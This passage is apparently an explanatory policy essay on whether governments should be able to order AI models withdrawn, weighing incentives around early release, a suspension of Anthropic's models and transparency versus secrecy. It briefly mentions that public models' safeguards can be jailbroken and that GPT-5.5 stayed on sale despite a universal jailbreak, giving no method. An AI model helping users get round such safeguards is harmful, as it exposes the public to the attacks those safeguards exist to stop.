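The best argument for a power to withdraw models is that competition rewards early release. A developer that launches first gains customers, but if its safeguards fail, the victims of an attack bear much of the harm. Waiting also feels pointless if a rival is about to release something similar. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will not slow development of its strongest models on its own, because it wants the whole industry to slow down. If every developer faced the same threat of withdrawal, a careful company would be less likely to lose customers to a reckless one.

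This threat also gives developers a reason to keep improving safeguards after launch. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that Anthropic's cautious release was justified, but pointed out that people can jailbreak the safeguards on a public model. Anthropic built a classifier during the suspension, which shows that a government can make a developer act quickly, even if that repair achieved little.

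The opposing argument is that the order punished a developer that had been unusually open. Anthropic had published detailed evidence of how well its models could hack and had let government testers examine them, yet it had to withdraw both models while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale despite a universal jailbreak. A competitor could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

The government can fairly reply that a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more harm and so deserves a stricter response. Officials also don't have to rely on what a developer publishes if they can test the model themselves. But testing in the United States is voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide its model's abilities can refuse to take part. The government could argue much more convincingly that it isn't punishing openness if the same tests applied to every leading developer.

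A second order would help show which account is more accurate. If officials withdrew a poorly protected model from a secretive developer and left a well-protected rival on sale, other companies would have a clear reason to spend more on safeguards. If officials again withdrew the model whose developer had disclosed the most, and left available a model with equally serious abilities and weaker safeguards, companies would have a reason to disclose less.
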